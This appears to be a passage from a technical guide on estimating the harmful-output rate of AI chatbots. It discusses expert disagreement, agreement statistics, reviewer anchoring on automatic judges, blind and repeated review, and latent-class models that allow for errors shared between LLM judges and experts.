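Repeated review can catch accidental mistakes, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button. If three reviewers independently mislabel 1% of harmless outputs this way, the majority label will be wrong for only about 0.03% of those outputs. But more reviews will not resolve a disagreement about what counts as harmful.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found disagreement of this kind among three psychiatrists. After a 90-minute calibration session, the psychiatrists independently rated 360 chatbot responses about mental health on eight five-point scales. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor, and the psychiatrists' values ranged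 from 0.09 to 0.30 across the scales, with 0.19 for the severity of potential harm.

The disagreement followed a pattern. On a scale measuring whether a response was clear about the limits of an AI, one psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and another gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, while the other was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be a therapist. Averaging their ratings gives a 3, which neither would endorse.

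These figures may exaggerate how often experts would disagree on a yes-or-no harm label. The stricter psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 on that scale, and an intraclass correlation tends to be low when ratings hardly vary. The paper also describes the harm scales inconsistently, with 5 as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another.

More specific questions may improve agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians from a trained group of six rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. They filled in a 30-item form about particular behaviours, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. All three agreed on 75% of the 450 ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77. All six clinicians worked for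 the company that ran the study, so clinicians from elsewhere might agree less.

Agreement can be even higher when annotators judge whether a model complied with a harmful request. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two annotators who could not see the automatic labels agreed on 182 of 183 responses.

For rare harms, a high percentage of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two experts each call 4 of 200 outputs harmful but have only 2 of those in common. They agree on 196 outputs, or 98%, yet each rejects half of the harm the other found. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

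κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.02² + 0.98², or 96.1%, so κ is only 0.49. In the study where annotators agreed in 182 of 183 cases, κ was 0.96, so they also agreed about which responses were unsafe.

The clinical study *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) reports that two clinicians agreed on 97.1% of the responses they could judge. Few of those responses were unsafe, and the figure excludes a third clinician whose labels diverged. The study also dropped 21 of 90 responses as truncated or impossible to judge, and a disproportionate share of these were responses that two automatic judges had both labeled unsafe. The 97.1% figure may therefore be a poor guide to how often experts agree on the responses that matter most for estimating a harmful rate.

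### Deciding whose view defines harm

When experts disagree about what counts as harmful, the developer must decide which rate to estimate. Suppose three experts could read the whole log without making mistakes. All three would call the same 4% of outputs harmful, exactly two would call another 3% harmful, and only one would call a further 6% harmful.

| Definition of harmful | Harmful rate |
|---|---|
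| A majority of the three experts says so | 4% + 3% = 7% |
| Average share of experts who say so | 4% + (2/3 × 3%) + (1/3 × 6%) = 8% |
| A written policy says so | 4% to 13%, if the policy only settles the contested outputs |

If each sampled output goes to one expert drawn at random from the panel, the stratified estimate targets the average share of the panel that would label an output harmful. The assignment has to be random because a strict expert who read all the unflagged outputs would raise the estimate and make the judge appear to miss more harm.

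Defining harm by majority vote requires several labels for each output, and the result depends on the size of the panel. If 40% of all qualified experts would call an output harmful, the majority of a random panel of three would call it harmful 35% of the time, and the majority of a very large panel almost never would. The developer therefore has to state how many experts vote and how it chose them.

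A written policy has to settle the questions that divide the experts, such as whether a chatbot must say it is an AI. A label that conflicts with the policy is then an error rather than a difference of opinion. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, advises that an expert panel may be able to write a reference standard for a test that has no accepted one. The panel should do this independently of the new test's results and ideally before anyone collects specimens. Similarly, if the developer wrote its policy after seeing the judge's verdicts, the definition of harm could shift toward whatever the judge flags.

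Sometimes the choice of whose rating to use makes little difference. Bentley and colleagues compared the majority rating in each group of three with the psychologist's rating, and the two differed on only 7 of the 450 ratings.

### Why reviewers should not see the verdict

A reviewer who sees the judge's verdict may lean toward it, an effect called anchoring. Suppose reviewers in the running example accept the verdict in half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. They would call 80 of the 160 harmless flagged outputs harmful, raising the apparent precision from 60% to 80%. They would also overlook 2 of the 4 misses. The estimated harmful rate would be

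0.08 × 0.80 + 0.92 × 0.01 = 7.3%

This is halfway between the original estimate of 6.64% and the uncorrected flagged rate of 8.0%. The judge's apparent sensitivity would rise from 72% to 87%. If reviewers always accepted the judge's verdict, the judge would appear to make no errors and the correction would be zero.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured anchoring in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. Five workers read each quote from community discussions and marked which themes appeared in it. Some saw themes suggested by GPT-4, while others worked alone. Without suggestions, 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked were marked by a majority of the five workers. With suggestions, 81% to 87% were, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions.

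The researchers then used the workers' majority labels to grade GPT-4. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although GPT-4's answers were the same. Anchoring also changed how common some themes appeared to be. The unassisted workers applied one theme to 4 of 200 quotes, while those who saw suggestions applied it to 19.

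Experts labelling harm might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers labelling themes, a question Schroeder and colleagues leave to future work. But anchoring affects factual questions too. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. They accepted more wrong suggestions when rejecting one meant supplying the correct figure themselves. A review form that demands a written reason only for overruling the judge could likewise lead experts to accept more of its wrong labels.

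Blind review hides the judge's verdict, score and explanation from experts so that they don't anchor on the verdict. Flagged and unflagged outputs should arrive in one shuffled queue, because separate queues would reveal the verdict. If the developer also wants experts to comment on the judge's reasoning, it can ask them after they submit their labels. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, used a labelling tool that locked each person's answers before showing the automatic labels and their rationales. It used only the blind answers as its main check on the automatic labels.

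### Reviewing some outputs twice

Blind review does not prevent slips, so the developer also needs to find out how often they occur. In the running example, a second round of review could work as follows.

1. Select all 4 unflagged outputs labelled harmful and a random 98 of the 196 labelled harmless.
2. Give them in shuffled order to a second expert, who sees neither the verdict nor the first label.
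3. Send disagreements to a third expert for adjudication, together with a random sample of the agreements.
4. Weight each final label by the inverse of its chance of selection for this round.

Suppose the final labels overturn 2 of the 4 misses, but 1 of the 98 supposedly harmless outputs turns out to be harmful. That output counts as two, so the estimated number of harmful outputs among the 200 would stay at 4 and the harmful rate at 6.64%. Rechecking only the 4 misses would have removed the false alarms without finding the overlooked harmful output, and the estimated rate would have fallen to 5.7%.

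*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar check of 1,400 labels on cybersecurity test tasks. Reviewers who could not see the existing labels re-examined 90 tasks, with extra tasks from the categories that recorded a problem. They changed two labels, both among the 25 tasks sampled from a category of 149. The estimated error rate for all 1,400 labels was (149/1,400) × (2/25), or 0.85%, compared with 2.2% in the unweighted sample. The researchers did not treat 0.85% as an upper limit, because the categories with no observed errors could still contain some.

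The third step includes agreements because two reviewers can make the same mistake. The FDA calls rechecking only the disagreements, as FAR.AI did, "discrepant resolution" and advises against calculating accuracy from the results. In the FDA's example, a new test and an imperfect older one agree on 211 of 220 people, but both are wrong about 7 of those. If a perfect third test settles only the 9 disagreements, the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 cases, or 98%. It actually detects 44 of 51, or 86%. The apparent share of people with the condition is also too low, at 21% instead of 23%.

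Adjudication works well when experts disagree because of a careless mistake. If they disagree on principle and no policy settles the matter, the adjudicator's opinion replaces the panel's, and a different adjudicator could produce a different estimate of the harmful rate.

### Latent-class models

Latent-class models estimate error rates without treating any reviewer as correct. They assume that each output has a true label that nobody observes, and look for the harmful rate and error rates that best explain the pattern of agreement. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the method for errors in patient records. For harm labels, it works like this:

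1. Give each output a starting probability of harm, such as the share of reviewers who called it harmful.
2. Treat those probabilities as fractional labels, and calculate the harmful rate and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use these figures to update each output's probability of harm, giving more weight to reviewers who appear more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

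Hui and Walter showed that two tests can be enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of disease. Each population's two-by-two table of results provides three independent proportions, and the total of six matches the number of unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two disease rates. The method requires each test's error rates to be the same in both populations, and the tests' errors to be independent given the truth. Among people who are ill, those missed by one test must be no more likely than the rest to be missed by the other, and the same must hold for false alarms among healthy people.

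Hui and Walter tried this on two tuberculosis skin tests, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The estimated disease rates were 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and the two tests missed an estimated 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis in the same sanatorium study, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. This close match is encouraging, but the errors of two skin tests may not be independent. Hui and Walter's own example of tests with independent errors was an X-ray and a blood test.

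A developer could treat the judge and the expert as the two tests, and ordinary and adversarial prompts as the two populations. But a judge's error rates often differ between these two kinds of prompts, and its errors may not be independent of the expert's.

### When the judge and the experts make the same mistakes

Suppose 500 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and the judge and the expert both catch the same 400 and miss the other 100, perhaps because the harm lies in technical details. They make no other errors. Because they agree on every output, a latent-class model that assumes their errors are independent would estimate a harmful rate of 4% and a sensitivity of 100% for both. The true figures are 5% and 80%. Adding more reviewers who miss the same 100 outputs would leave the estimates wrong but make them look more certain.

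Blind review cannot prevent shared errors, because two reviewers can misjudge the same output without seeing each other's labels. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that medical tests can share errors if they are all less sensitive to mild disease. Similarly, a judge and an expert may both catch blatant harm and miss subtle harm.

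Language models used as judges often make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to check feedback on students' programs. Most caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, and a majority vote caught only 19%. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that repeated answers from one model were also strongly correlated, and that a latent-class model that ignored this correlation gave biased and overconfident estimates.

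A developer can use a latent-class model that allows for shared errors, but the labels may not show which version of the model is right. The FDA warns that different latent-class models can fit the same data equally well and give very different accuracy estimates, and it recommends reporting results from several. A simulation in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* still supports using these models. Wrongly assuming independent errors biased the results, but treating an imperfect test as perfect was much worse.

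Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that without independence or outside information about accuracy, a panel of language models is compatible with any harmful rate from 0% to 100%. However many models vote, their answers could have the same distribution for harmful and harmless outputs, in which case the votes carry no information about the rate. Outside limits on accuracy make the votes useful again. If the labels have a sensitivity of at least Se and a specificity of at least Sp, and they call a share *r* of the log harmful, the true rate *h* satisfies

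(*r* + Sp − 1) / Sp ≤ *h* ≤ *r* / Se

The same limits apply to expert labels. If *r* is 6.64% and the experts have a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 99%, the harmful rate is between 5.7% and 7.4%, before allowing for sampling error. This range holds even if the experts and the judge make exactly the same mistakes.

To support the 99% figure, the developer could mix into the experts' queue 300 outputs that a slower, more thorough examination has shown to be harmless. If the experts call none of them harmful, their false-alarm rate is no more than about 1% by the rule of three, provided the 300 are as easy to mistake for harm as the harmless outputs in the log. Running the judge on the same 300 would also help test for shared errors. If the judge flagged 9 and the experts instead called 3 harmful, both would be wrong on about 0.09 outputs on average if their errors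 were independent, so even 2 shared errors would be strong evidence against independence.
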